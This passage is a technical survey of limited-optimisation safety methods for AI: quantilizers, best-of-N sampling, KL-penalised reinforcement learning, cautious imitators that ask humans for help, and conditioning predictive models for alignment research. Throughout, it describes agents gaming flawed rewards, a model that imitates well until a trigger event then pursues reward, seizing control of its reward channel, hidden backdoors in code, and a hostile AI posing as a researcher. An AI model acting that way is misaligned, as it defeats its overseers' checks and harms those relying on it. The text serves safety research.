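Other commenters there described how to build a quantilizer from a language model. The developer samples many outputs to estimate what score marks the top 1%, then keeps sampling until an output exceeds that score. Best-of-N sampling is a simpler approximation that draws N outputs and returns the highest-scoring one. The best of 100 samples falls in the top 1% about 63% of the time.

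### The limit on expected cost

A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Best-of-N sampling has the same property with N in place of 1/q, because an output can only be chosen if it is among the N samples, and its chance of being among them is at most N times its chance of being drawn in a single sample.

The limit on cost follows directly. Let c(a) be the cost of action a, which is never negative. Then

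Σ R(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(a) c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the human's. If the human's average action does $5 of hidden damage, a 0.1-quantilizer does at most $50 on average and a 0.01-quantilizer at most $500. The proof doesn't depend on what the cost measures, so it covers harm that no reviewer would notice, provided the human rarely causes that harm.

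Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal when the designers want to limit expected cost in the worst case and know only that costs are never negative and that the human's expected cost is small. If a strategy makes some action 200 times as likely as the human does, the worst case puts all the cost on that action, and the strategy's expected cost is then 200 times the human's. To guarantee at most 100 times the human's expected cost, a strategy must therefore make no action more than 100 times as likely as the human does. The highest-scoring strategy within this limit is exactly a 0.01-quantilizer, which gives the best action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

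Taylor's result relies on the assumption that costs are never negative. Ryan Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divided the true value of an action into an explicit score and a hidden part that the score omits. In these terms, Taylor assumed that the hidden part can only make things worse, and Carey extended the result to hidden benefits of limited size. If hidden benefits have no limit but hidden losses do, either pure imitation or pure maximisation gives a better guarantee than anything in between. If neither has a limit, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

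Suppose an engineer skips a safety test on half of all jobs, at a hidden cost of 1,000 each time. On the other half, the engineer does a check that nobody asked for, with a hidden benefit of 1,000, so the average hidden cost is zero. If the score rewards speed, a 0.5-quantilizer skips the test every time. Its hidden cost is then 1,000 on every job, although the guarantee limits its average to twice the engineer's, which is zero. So the guarantee can fail when the human's average cost is low partly because of good habits that the score doesn't reward.

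MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular choices in a row, and the human makes each of them a tenth of the time. The human causes the disaster once in 10 billion runs. If a system quantilizes each choice separately at q = 0.1, and its score favours those choices, it causes the disaster every time. Quantilizing over complete plans would limit the chance to one in a billion, but the developer would then need a trusted distribution over them.

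### When the base distribution is a learned imitation

Taylor and colleagues call the choice of base distribution the main problem with quantilizers. A random action from the distribution must be safe, and a random action from its top 1% must be likely to solve the task. Nobody knows how to write down such a distribution, so the natural substitute is a model that has learned to imitate people.

Suppose the total variation distance between the human and the imitator is δ, and every cost lies between 0 and C. The imitator's expected cost can exceed the human's by at most δC, which happens if it moves a probability of δ from harmless actions to the worst ones. Quantilizing multiplies this excess along with everything else:

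expected cost ≤ (human's expected cost + δC) / q.

If C is one million and δ is one in a million, δC is 1. Reviewers could easily miss an error this rare, but at q = 0.01 the imitation error alone can raise the expected cost by as much as 100. If the human's own expected cost is 1, the limit on expected cost doubles from 100 to 200.

With the exact human distribution, the harm from a single action needs no upper limit, as long as the human's average harm stays low. A learned copy does need a limit, because its errors may fall on the most harmful actions. Catastrophes are easier to analyze using probabilities. If the human never causes one, a 0.01-quantilizer built on this imitator causes one with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 per choice, though this risk adds up over many choices.

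A developer who measures the imitator by its log loss can sometimes get a tighter limit on harm than Pinsker's inequality gives. At an excess loss of a millionth of a nat, the inequality allows a total variation distance of about 0.0007, so a 0.01-quantilizer might do harm in 7% of its choices. But if the human does a particular kind of harm only once in a million actions, an imitator with that excess loss can do it at most about three times in a million, because a higher rate would mean a larger excess loss. The quantilizer then does that harm in at most about 0.03% of its choices. A low log loss is therefore more reassuring when the human rarely does harm, although the developer still has to know how much of the loss is excess.

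### How selection concentrates rare harmful outputs

These limits describe the worst case, in which every harmful output scores higher than every harmless one. If an imitator has a contamination rate ε of one in 10,000, the quantilizer then keeps all the harmful outputs and discards most of the rest, so the harmful share rises to ε/q. The table compares this with taking the best of 1/q samples.

| q | Harmful share of a quantilizer's choices | Harmful share with the best of 1/q samples |
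|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 63% |

If harmful outputs have the same distribution of scores as other outputs, their share stays at 0.01% for every q, and if they all score badly, the quantilizer removes them. Their share rises if the errors that people miss also tend to raise the score. This may often happen, since a program that secretly cheats on its tests gets full marks.

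*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a small example of the same effect. A model has three possible outputs. The first two have probabilities of 49% each and true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and a true acceptability of 0.4, but a flaw in the scoring gives it the highest score. Sampling without selection gives an average acceptability of 0.74. A 0.5-quantilizer raises this to 0.88, because it drops the second output and chooses the third only 4% of the time. At q = 0.1 the average falls to 0.80, and at q = 0.02 it falls to 0.4, because the system always chooses the third output.

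The score in this example misorders two outputs drawn at random from the model only about 4% of the time, so a developer who checked it on typical outputs would have little reason to expect hard selection to choose the worst one.

Recent research on this trade-off mostly concerns best-of-N sampling. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the problem as a threshold beyond which further selection lowers the true reward while the measured reward keeps rising. In the three-output example, the threshold is a q of about 0.5. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-N sampling has this problem when N is large, and offers an algorithm whose performance does not decline as N grows.

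In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) reach a more favourable verdict on best-of-N. They measure success by win rate, which is how often an output beats one from the original model. They prove that best-of-N is optimal by this measure if N is well chosen, but its win rate decays when N is too large. Their remedy penalises raising an output's probability above a set multiple of its original value, which resembles the quantilizer's limit of 1/q. They prove that the resulting win rate does not decay with N.

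This suggests that such methods are useful, but win rate is a poor measure of safety because a catastrophic output counts as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly clumsy one. A system that won 99% of its comparisons and committed sabotage in the other 1% would score very well.

A developer who knew the contamination rate could keep q well above it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues argue that models answering billions of queries a day will produce even very unlikely harmful outputs, and they propose a method for estimating the probability of such outputs. These estimates could help with harms that a person or a classifier would recognise.

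Difficult tasks, however, require a smaller q. In *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, Taylor considers an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a human would, so its imitation of a human solver rarely completes the grid. A quantilizer based on that imitation will usually fail too unless q is very small, and a very small q leaves little of the safety guarantee. Taylor suggests that the human may have to adapt partway to the AI. A penalty on KL divergence, the usual alternative to quantilizing, sets no firm limit on how much more likely a single action can become.

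The same difficulty applies to harder tasks. Suppose an imitator writes a sound program for a difficult task once in 1,000 attempts, and once in 10,000 writes one that works equally well but contains a hidden backdoor. If q is small enough to ensure that the quantilizer chooses a working program, it will choose one with the backdoor one time in 11. If the task is so hard that the imitator writes a sound program only once in 10,000 attempts, and the backdoor rate stays the same, it will choose one with the backdoor half the time.

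### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in 2019 on three simple control tasks. In each task the system received a flawed score, while Carey measured its true performance separately. Carey trained networks to imitate only the fraction of human demonstrations with the highest flawed scores. Carey then compared these networks with an imitator of all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the flawed score.

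| Task | Human demonstrations | Flawed score | True aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reach the finish quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far the robot leans forward | Keep going and cover distance |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers |

The reinforcement learning agents exploited the scores in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball so that it bounced indefinitely. The agents scored well but performed badly, and the quantilizers performed better on every task.

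The quantilizers compared less favorably with plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q at 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey reports in the abstract that quantilizing outperformed the baselines, but the results fully support this only for the comparison with the reinforcement learning agents.

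Quantilizing worked best in Hopper, contrary to what one would expect from the theory. Only Video Pinball met the conditions for the guarantee, because its hidden penalty could never be positive. Hopper's better result may be partly due to the amount of data, since the top 1% of the demonstrations is about 38 in Hopper but only about four in Video Pinball.

Carey named two sources of error that the theory leaves out. The quantilizers had a sample of human behaviour rather than the base distribution, and their networks only approximated the distribution they were supposed to follow. The experiments did not measure how much each contributed, so they can't show whether rare copying errors become more common in the way the formula allows.

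Carey selected real human demonstrations first and then trained the imitator on them, so the selection could not favour the imitator's own mistakes. If the finished imitator is within δ of the selected human behaviour, its expected cost is at most the human's cost divided by q, plus δC. In the earlier example, the copying error would add at most 1 instead of 100. But at q = 0.01 the developer has to discard 99% of the demonstrations, which will probably make δ larger. The system also can't find solutions better than the best ones people have demonstrated.

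*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) also studies quantilizing, but without human demonstrations. It considers agents whose reward signal is false in some situations. In one example, an agent that maximises the signal settles in a place where the reward is false. A quantilizing agent divides its time equally between that place and one where the reward is real, so it loses about half as much. Spreading its choices helps only if the reward is real in most situations where the signal is high.

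### Whether quantilizing makes an imitator safer

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post that expands on Taylor's paper, argues that quantilizing adds little to the underlying model. The post's example is a language model trained on human writing and prompted to describe how a good person would accomplish some task. A single sample will probably be about as safe and as useful as a random good person's plan. It is very unlikely to lead to a takeover of the world or to solve quantum chemistry.

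Drawing more samples and keeping the best makes the output more capable but less typical of the model. The model might at first imitate an excellent biologist on an ordinary day, then the same biologist having the best insight of their life, then a biologist more capable than anyone alive. With enough selection, it might imitate a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. The author concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its model to the extent that it is more powerful.

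The post also argues that quantilizing adds little ability for the computing power it uses. Halving the set of acceptable outputs counts as one bit of selection. Choosing from the top 1% provides 6.6 bits and takes about 100 samples, while choosing from the top millionth provides 20 bits and takes about a million. A developer could probably gain more by spending the same computing power on a larger model.

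One reply accepted much of this but disputed the purpose of quantilizers. The commenter saw them as a safer alternative to systems that don't start from a model of human behaviour, for cases where the training distribution is safe and the task needs little selection. Carey's results fit this view, since the quantilizers clearly improved on reinforcement learning but not reliably on imitation. The commenter thought the danger of an unsafe training distribution mattered more than the statistical trade-off. Developers might avoid the extra computation by training a second model on the selected outputs, but that model would also learn any harmful outputs that passed the selection.

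Another commenter pointed out that the guarantee depends on a limit on each action's hidden cost, and the post's author doubted that any useful limit exists. This objection is serious for a quantilizer built on a learned model, because if the worst outcome is human extinction, C is so large that δ would have to be far smaller than any test could confirm.

A third commenter suggested raising the standard gradually. The model would produce work from the top 5% of what it had seen, learn from that work, and repeat, so that its standard for fairly good biology research would rise over time. The author replied that there could be a continuous path from an average human to a very dangerous model. The quantilizer's limit raises the same concern, because each round can make an output up to 20 times as likely, and three rounds can make it up to 8,000 times as likely as at the start. A harmful output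 with an initial probability of one in 10,000 could then make up 80% of what the model produces, even if each round copied the previous one perfectly.

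## Reinforcement learning held close to an imitator, and imitators that ask for help

A quantilizer sets a firm cap on how much more likely an output can become. Developers of language models have more often used a softer limit. They train an imitator on human writing, then use reinforcement learning to train a copy of it, called the agent, to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the imitator. The penalty is meant to let the agent improve at its task while still behaving much as a person would. But the penalty depends on distance from the imitator, not from the human, so the agent may be able to exploit errors in the imitator that are far too rare for any reviewer to see.

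### How the penalty works

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual objective. Training maximises

average reward − β × KL(agent‖imitator),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward often comes from a model that has learned to predict human ratings, and an agent trained on that score alone may exploit the model's mistakes.

If training fully succeeds, the agent's probability of each output x is proportional to

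imitator(x) × e^(reward(x)/β).

With β at 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies the odds of an output by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Suppose the imitator produces a harmful output one time in 10,000, and this output scores 1 while everything else scores 0. The agent then produces it 69% of the time, whereas a 0.01-quantilizer would produce it at most 1% of the time.

If the base were an exact copy of the human, any finite KL limit would rule out everything the human would never do. A limit on total variation distance would not, because with a limit of 1%, the best-scoring agent would move one percentage point of probability onto the highest-scoring behaviour, even if the human would never do it.

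Some developers no longer use the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a method for training models to reason at length, drops it because such models have to move far from their starting point. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training without the penalty easily collapsed, and that a β of 0.0001 prevented this. At that strength the penalty stabilises training but can hardly restrain an agent that has found a high-scoring shortcut.

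### Closeness does not carry over

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio, Marcus Hutter and Stuart Russell studied the case where the base is a learned copy of a trusted human. Their first example has only two outcomes. Suppose the human always does A, while the imitator and the agent both do B 0.5% of the time. The imitator is a good copy by the usual measure, since KL(human‖imitator) is only 0.005 nats. KL(agent‖imitator) is zero because the two behave identically. Yet KL(agent‖human) is infinite, because the human never does B.

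KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, and training an imitator on prediction makes only KL(human‖imitator) small. For ordinary distances, the triangle inequality guarantees that two towns each within a mile of a third are within two miles of each other.

The agent in this example is no worse than the imitator. A reward that favours B is dangerous because the agent can then use its whole KL allowance to do B more often. The table shows how often the agent can do B if the imitator does it once in 10,000 times.

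| Total KL divergence allowed | Highest possible chance that the agent does B |
|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.01% |
| 0.1 nats | 2.3% |
| 1 nat | 16% |
| 5 nats | 62% |
| 9.2 nats | 100% |

If the base were the human's exact policy, every entry in the right-hand column would be zero.

### After an unprecedented event

The main theorem in the 2024 paper suggests that some of an imitator's rare errors will remain however much training data it has. The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the human's behaviour. Each program starts with a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so simpler explanations count for more, and the imitator adjusts the weights as it observes the human. This method of prediction is called Solomonoff induction.

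The theorem says that when a simple event happens for the first time, some policy earns almost the highest possible reward at a small cost in KL divergence from the imitator, however safe the human is. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the human. Write a switching version that makes the same predictions until the new event happens, and from then on predicts whatever actions earn the most reward.
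2. The switching version needs extra code to recognise the event, calculate the reward and search for good actions. If this takes Δ bits, the switching version starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
3. Before the event, the two versions make identical predictions, so no amount of data about the human can change the ratio of their weights.
4. When the event happens, the switching versions together still hold at least about 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives the reward-maximising behaviour at least that much probability.
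5. An agent that adopts this behaviour pays a cost of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. It pays only once, however long it continues.

Suppose Δ is 1,000 bits. An imitator running on its own would then have as little as a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of switching, and no reviewer would ever see it happen. For the agent, switching uses at most 693 nats. Even a limit of 0.001 nats per token allows 1,000 nats over a million tokens, which is more than enough. The agent can also imitate the human until a suitable event occurs without using any of this allowance.

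Near-maximal reward would not be a problem if the reward captured everything people want. Cohen, Bengio, Hutter and Russell consider an agent that acts in the real world and could permanently secure the highest reward by taking control of the process that delivers it. They assume that only unsafe strategies like this achieve near-maximal reward, and that the agent is clever enough to find them. The danger therefore comes from optimising the reward, not from the imitator, which fits Cohen and Hutter's later argument that imitation alone is probably safe.

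More training data helps only because it includes more of the simple events, so the simplest event that is still new takes longer to describe. The researchers give the example that the simplest new event in the past month of your life was only slightly more complicated than the simplest new event in your second month. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even the logarithm of the logarithm of the time elapsed.

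For example, an agent that has taken a billion actions has yet to take its trillionth, and "a trillion" takes hardly more code to write than "a billion". The earlier example of an imitator that copies its human perfectly until it sees a 2027 date also involves a simple event that is new to the agent. The proof does not establish how soon the next simple event will come, and an agent may never reach its trillionth action. But new situations are common in practice. The researchers point out that self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

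The theorem has other limits. No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and nobody knows how closely neural networks resemble it. The proof also shows only that there is a high-reward policy with a small penalty for departing from the imitator. An agent that learns by trial and error would be very unlikely to find behaviour with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the result applies mainly to agents that can find it by planning.

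### The teacher that stopped talking

The researchers tested whether anything similar happens in practice by training an agent on top of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that had learned only to predict text. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a chat, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small classifier rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this rating as its reward. Each chat ended at 256 tokens.

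At first the researchers used a fixed penalty per token, as is usual, but could not find a good strength for it. Once the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty effectively stopped constraining it, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this also prevented learning. So they built a network that could not exceed a set KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole chat. They trained three agents with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, but discarded one of those four because it earned much less reward than the others.

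The agents with a KL limit of 20 nats learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and a silent teacher usually got a silent student. Most of the KL divergence from Mixtral came in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral also assigned high probability to continued silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. These agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more turns, and so more rewards, into each chat. The agents with a limit of 10 nats used almost all of it to move towards silence, with moderate success.

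OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the agent named first.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

A KL divergence of 10 nats from the imitator is enough for an agent to always do something that the imitator does once in about 22,000 chats. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was further from the human data than from Mixtral, as in the two-outcome example. They could not measure this directly, though. Mixtral learned from a wide range of text, which may include broken or cut-off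 transcripts, so it may have copied some of the silence from its data.

When the researchers doubled the length of the chats but kept the same limit on total divergence, the average divergence per token halved. But empty replies stayed about as frequent for the 10-nat agents and became more frequent for the 20-nat agents. The researchers concluded that developers should watch the total divergence, not the average per token.

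The experiment supports the argument's claim that an agent can accept a one-time penalty to move an imitator into a simple pattern, then stay there with little further penalty. It does not test the claim that reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general, since silence was both simple and well rewarded in this set-up. It also produced only a nuisance, a silent teacher, rather than a catastrophe, and involved no unprecedented event.

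### Later evidence on the penalty

Other researchers have found that the penalty often fails to prevent agents from exploiting a faulty reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained with penalty weights from zero to 0.1 learned to get high scores from a 14-billion-parameter judge. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar exploitation at every weight. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that this can happen because the penalty limits how far an agent moves but not in which direction.

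The penalty can even preserve bad behaviour. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied small models that could pass an automatic check either by solving the problem or by cheating. In one setting, training without a penalty reduced cheating. A strong penalty prevented this, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. Staying close to an imitator helps only if the imitator's mix of honest and dishonest answers is better than the one training would otherwise produce.

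Some evidence also favours the penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that, with an ordinary learned reward, an agent trained with the penalty performed much better than one trained without it. The penalty became unnecessary once the researchers retrained the reward model to be pessimistic, so that it no longer overrated unfamiliar outputs.

The penalty can fail because of errors in the reward, even when the base is an exact copy of the human. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this can happen if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large ones are not rare enough. Suppose the human produces some useless output once in a billion times, and a fault in the reward gives it a score of one million. An agent that produces it once in 1,000 times raises its average reward by about 1,000 points, while diverging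 from the human by only 0.013 nats. The rest of its behaviour need not improve. If the errors are light-tailed, a suitably weak penalty leads to real improvement. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to be light-tailed, but they warned that future sources of reward might not be.

These studies concern faults in the reward, not the gaps in the imitator that the 2024 theorem addresses, and none tests what an agent does after something new happens. In a discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong, one reader compared the silent teacher to images altered slightly to fool a classifier. The reader suggested comparing text with the imitator at several scales, because a strange transcript would probably also have a strange summary. That might catch the silent teacher, but not a backdoor in a program that otherwise looks normal.

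### Learners that know what they know

The theorem depends on an imitator that gives some probability to every behaviour it cannot rule out. Cohen, Bengio, Hutter and Russell propose to remedy this with an imitator that asks the human in such cases. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) introduced a simpler forerunner, "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, in *Knows What It Knows*.

For each input, a KWIK learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know", in which case it sees the correct answer or a noisy observation of it. A single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure. The learner must keep its chance of failure below a set level and say "I don't know" fewer than a set number of times. An adversary may choose the inputs, so the guarantee does not assume that future inputs resemble past ones.

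The simplest method is to list every hypothesis and discard those that turn out to be wrong. The learner answers when the remaining hypotheses agree about an input and asks for help when they disagree. Each reply eliminates at least one hypothesis, so with N hypotheses and no noise, the learner asks at most N−1 times.

Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one customer starts fights and another prevents them. The owner wants to predict whether a given group will fight. With 20 customers there are 1,048,576 possible groups, but only 380 ways to assign the two roles. A learner that compares these 380 hypotheses needs at most 379 answers, while one that memorises each group separately might need over a million.

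This method would have helped the tank-spotting network. Taylor and colleagues imagine a learner with two hypotheses, that the user cares about the type of tank or that the user cares about brightness. Both fit the training photographs, but they imply different labels for an American tank in sunshine, so the learner asks. Similarly, with Yudkowsky's tenth barrel, a learner that still took the possibility of white balls seriously would ask before answering "red".

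KWIK learning needs many answers when people are inconsistent. By Li and colleagues' formula, learning the probability of a yes-or-no choice with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 answers for accuracy within one percentage point, and about 184 million for accuracy within one in 10,000. Some kinds of rule are also far harder to learn without mistakes. For example, a rule might give "yes" only when certain of 40 conditions all hold. A learner that is allowed to guess makes at most 41 mistakes in learning this rule, while a KWIK learner may have to ask about a million times.

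The guarantee also requires one of the hypotheses to be correct. In the talk that MIRI published, Taylor called this one of the main problems with KWIK learning, because the real universe is too big to fit into anyone's hypotheses. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) relaxes the requirement, but Taylor and colleagues note that the number of questions may then grow exponentially with the number of variables, even for simple linear rules.

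### An imitator that hands over control

Cohen and colleagues extended the idea to copying a person who acts at random to some degree, in a world that never restarts. Their imitator keeps a large set of models of the human, each with a weight that depends on how well it has predicted the human's actions. Before each action, it does three things:

1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps those it must take seriously. A model qualifies if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
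2. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models gives.
3. It acts according to those lowest probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the human to choose the action.

Suppose one model assigns a 90% probability to the human approving a request, and another assigns 60%. The lowest probabilities are 60% for approval and 10% for refusal, so the imitator approves 60% of the time, refuses 10% and asks the human the remaining 30%. If any serious model assigns zero probability to the human taking an action, the imitator will not take it on its own.

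The researchers tested this on a made-up travel agency, where the human recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. A client quits once it becomes clear that the recommendations don't follow their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of the human. Over 32,768 steps, of which about 12,300 called for a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average, or on about 4% of the recommendations. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

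### How rare events stay rare

If the true model of the human is among those the imitator takes seriously, the imitator's own probability for an action is never higher than the human's. The imitator asks for help with probability θ, and the human then acts, which adds at most θ times the human's probability. The total chance of any action is therefore at most 1+θ times what it would be if the human were in charge. In the example above, if the first model is correct, a refusal happens 10% + 30% × 10% = 13% of the time, compared with 10% for the human.

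These factors multiply over time. If θ is never above 1% during 100 steps, no event can become more than 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times as likely as under the human. This includes events that unfold over many steps, so the guarantee covers the situations that an imitator's own mistakes could lead to. An event the human would never cause remains impossible. But the guarantee holds only if an action has the same effects whoever chose it. If clients left as soon as they heard that a machine was involved, for example, no imitator could reproduce the human's results.

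Cohen and colleagues proved a more general bound for an imitator that starts out knowing nothing about the human. It limits the probability of any event over a given number of steps, and it approaches zero as the human's probability of causing that event does, but extremely slowly. Suppose there are two possible actions, the true model starts with a weight of 1%, and α is 0.01%. Even for a single step, the bound falls below 100% only when the human's probability is less than about 1 in 10^73,000. So in practice the theorem protects against things the human would never do, but gives little assurance about things the human does rarely.

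Their limit on the number of questions is just as loose. It guarantees that the imitator asks less and less often, although the imitator may never stop completely. For the travel agency, if all the models start with equal weight, the limit would allow more than 10⁵⁰ questions, while the imitator needed 487. The researchers call the limit's dependence on the true model's starting weight a weakness and do not know whether a better proof could remove it. Having the imitator watch the human first would usually help, because each model that fails leaves more weight for the true one. It would help much less if many models behaved identically at first and then went wrong one at a time.

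### Using the cautious imitator as the base

The 2024 paper suggests putting this imitator in place of the ordinary one in KL-penalised training. If the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the human does, then

KL(agent‖human) ≤ KL(agent‖cautious imitator).

Limiting the agent's distance from the cautious imitator therefore also limits its distance from the human, which solves the problem in the two-outcome example. If even one serious model assigns B zero probability, so does the cautious imitator, and no finite limit allows the agent to do B.

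After an unprecedented event, the serious models may still include the switching programs, but they also include models that predict the human will carry on as usual. The agent gives each action the lowest probability that any serious model assigns to it, so the reward-maximising behaviour gets no more probability than it has under the true model. When the models disagree, the agent has to ask for help instead of exploiting the disagreement. For this to work, it must be able to decline to act.

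The protection depends on how rarely the human does harmful things. If the human does something harmful in one run in 22,000, a 10-nat allowance lets the agent do it every time. The claim of protection is therefore about things the human never attempts.

One reader on LessWrong objected that such a plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that what an AI learns from rewards also extends only so far beyond past experience, so imitation may be no more limited. The first answered that people can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even when some of the steps leading to it are unlike anything they would do. The researchers accept part of this objection. They expect the method to let an AI perform somewhat above human level without catastrophe, but perhaps not as well as AI could.

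### Why nobody has to notice the error

When the cautious imitator asks for help, the human does the task themselves instead of judging whether a proposed action looks safe. If the task is to write a program, the human only has to avoid writing a backdoor, rather than find one in someone else's program.

No one has to identify the hostile models, either. As long as the serious set includes an accurate model of the human, a hostile model can make the imitator ask for help more often but cannot make it act.

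This human chooses the action before anything happens, unlike an overseer who checks a random sample of decisions, so the protection extends to a critical decision that comes up only once. But someone must always be available, which is hard to arrange for a system that makes thousands of decisions a minute, especially early on, when it asks for help most often.

### What the method requires

The guarantees depend on the imitator's set of models including the true model of the human. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is often unrealistic, since any computer model of a person will differ from the real person in some way. They think it plausible that a close approximation would be enough, but they have not proved it.

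Developers also have to choose α well below the true model's starting weight, which they don't know. If the true model starts at one in a million and α is one in a billion, the true model has at least a 99.9% chance of staying in the serious set forever. The imitator may drop the true model and fail to ask when it should if α is too high, but if α is too low, the set includes so many models that the imitator asks constantly. Learning by trial and error assumes that no single mistake does too much harm, so *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) also investigates when a learner with a human supervisor can have a formal guarantee against irreparable harm.

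The largest obstacle is computation, because the full method compares a vast number of programs before every action and nobody knows how to approximate this for a large model. Cohen, Bengio, Hutter and Russell could therefore test for the problem but could not test their solution.

A substitute that takes less computation is to train a handful of neural networks and ask for help when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Menda and others in which an imitator that did this was more robust, though only in an environment that could restart after a failure. In the 2024 paper, they hesitate to recommend such a group where a catastrophe is possible, unless they have strong reason to think it covers every important explanation of the human's behaviour. If every network in the group had learned to sort tanks by brightness, they would all agree about an American tank in sunshine,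 and the system would give the wrong answer without asking for help.

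## Emulating human researchers to do alignment research

A cautious imitator can hand difficult decisions to people only if they have time to answer. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, has few experts and may not have much time. Several proposals would therefore have a model write what careful human researchers would have written, but much faster. If the imitation is accurate, the model should be at least as likely as the researchers to find a way to build safe AI. People can also read the output before acting on it, but this helps only if they can find the mistakes, and research is unusually hard to check.

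### Asking a predictive model for research

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) start with a language model that has learned only to predict text. They picture it as a model of the world plus a "camera", the process that collected its training data. Given an opening passage, the model predicts what would probably follow if that passage had really appeared in the data. They call this conditioning, and suggest choosing passages that lead the model to predict people doing good safety research.

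A model's output depends heavily on the passage it is given to continue. When the researchers gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, it wrote an introduction that claimed to solve the problem. But a model that predicts a paper claiming a solution may not be making its best attempt to find one.

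The model may also predict an AI author instead of a human one. Another version of GPT-3.5, continuing an article called "The future of AI", ended it with a line crediting an AI writer. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to happen more often as AI text becomes more common and improves. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game of chess probably came from great human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, if asked for research far beyond human ability, the model may predict an AI author, perhaps a hostile one that poses as a researcher to manipulate its readers.

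For example, suppose the model gives a 0.1% chance that a hostile superintelligence already exists in secret and would fake any document people ask for. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that this AI wrote the document.

| Requested document | Chance that people would write it | Chance that the hostile AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| A solid paper on a familiar topic | 50% | 0.2% |
| A major advance | 1% | 9% |
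| A full solution within a year | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

These figures are too high if a hostile AI might not bother to fake the document, but the pattern remains. The model doesn't need to be superintelligent to do harm this way. A human researcher would also be a dangerous adviser if they tried hard to write what a hostile superintelligence would write.

Unlike in an ordinary copying error, the model may predict as well as its evidence allows, but the demonstrator it imitates is no longer the trusted researcher. A low log loss on human papers would not rule this out, because none of those papers contains a full solution to alignment.

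Hubinger and colleagues consider describing a world in which advanced AI is unlikely, such as one where a disaster has destroyed the chip factories. This makes it less likely that someone builds a hostile AI later, but does not rule out one that already exists and has faked the evidence of the disaster. They also suggest starting with modest requests, making them gradually more ambitious, and stopping when the answers no longer improve. Even then, the method could achieve at most roughly what a group of highly capable people could in about five years under ideal conditions. They hope this would be enough to help align the next, more powerful models.

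### Copying one trusted researcher

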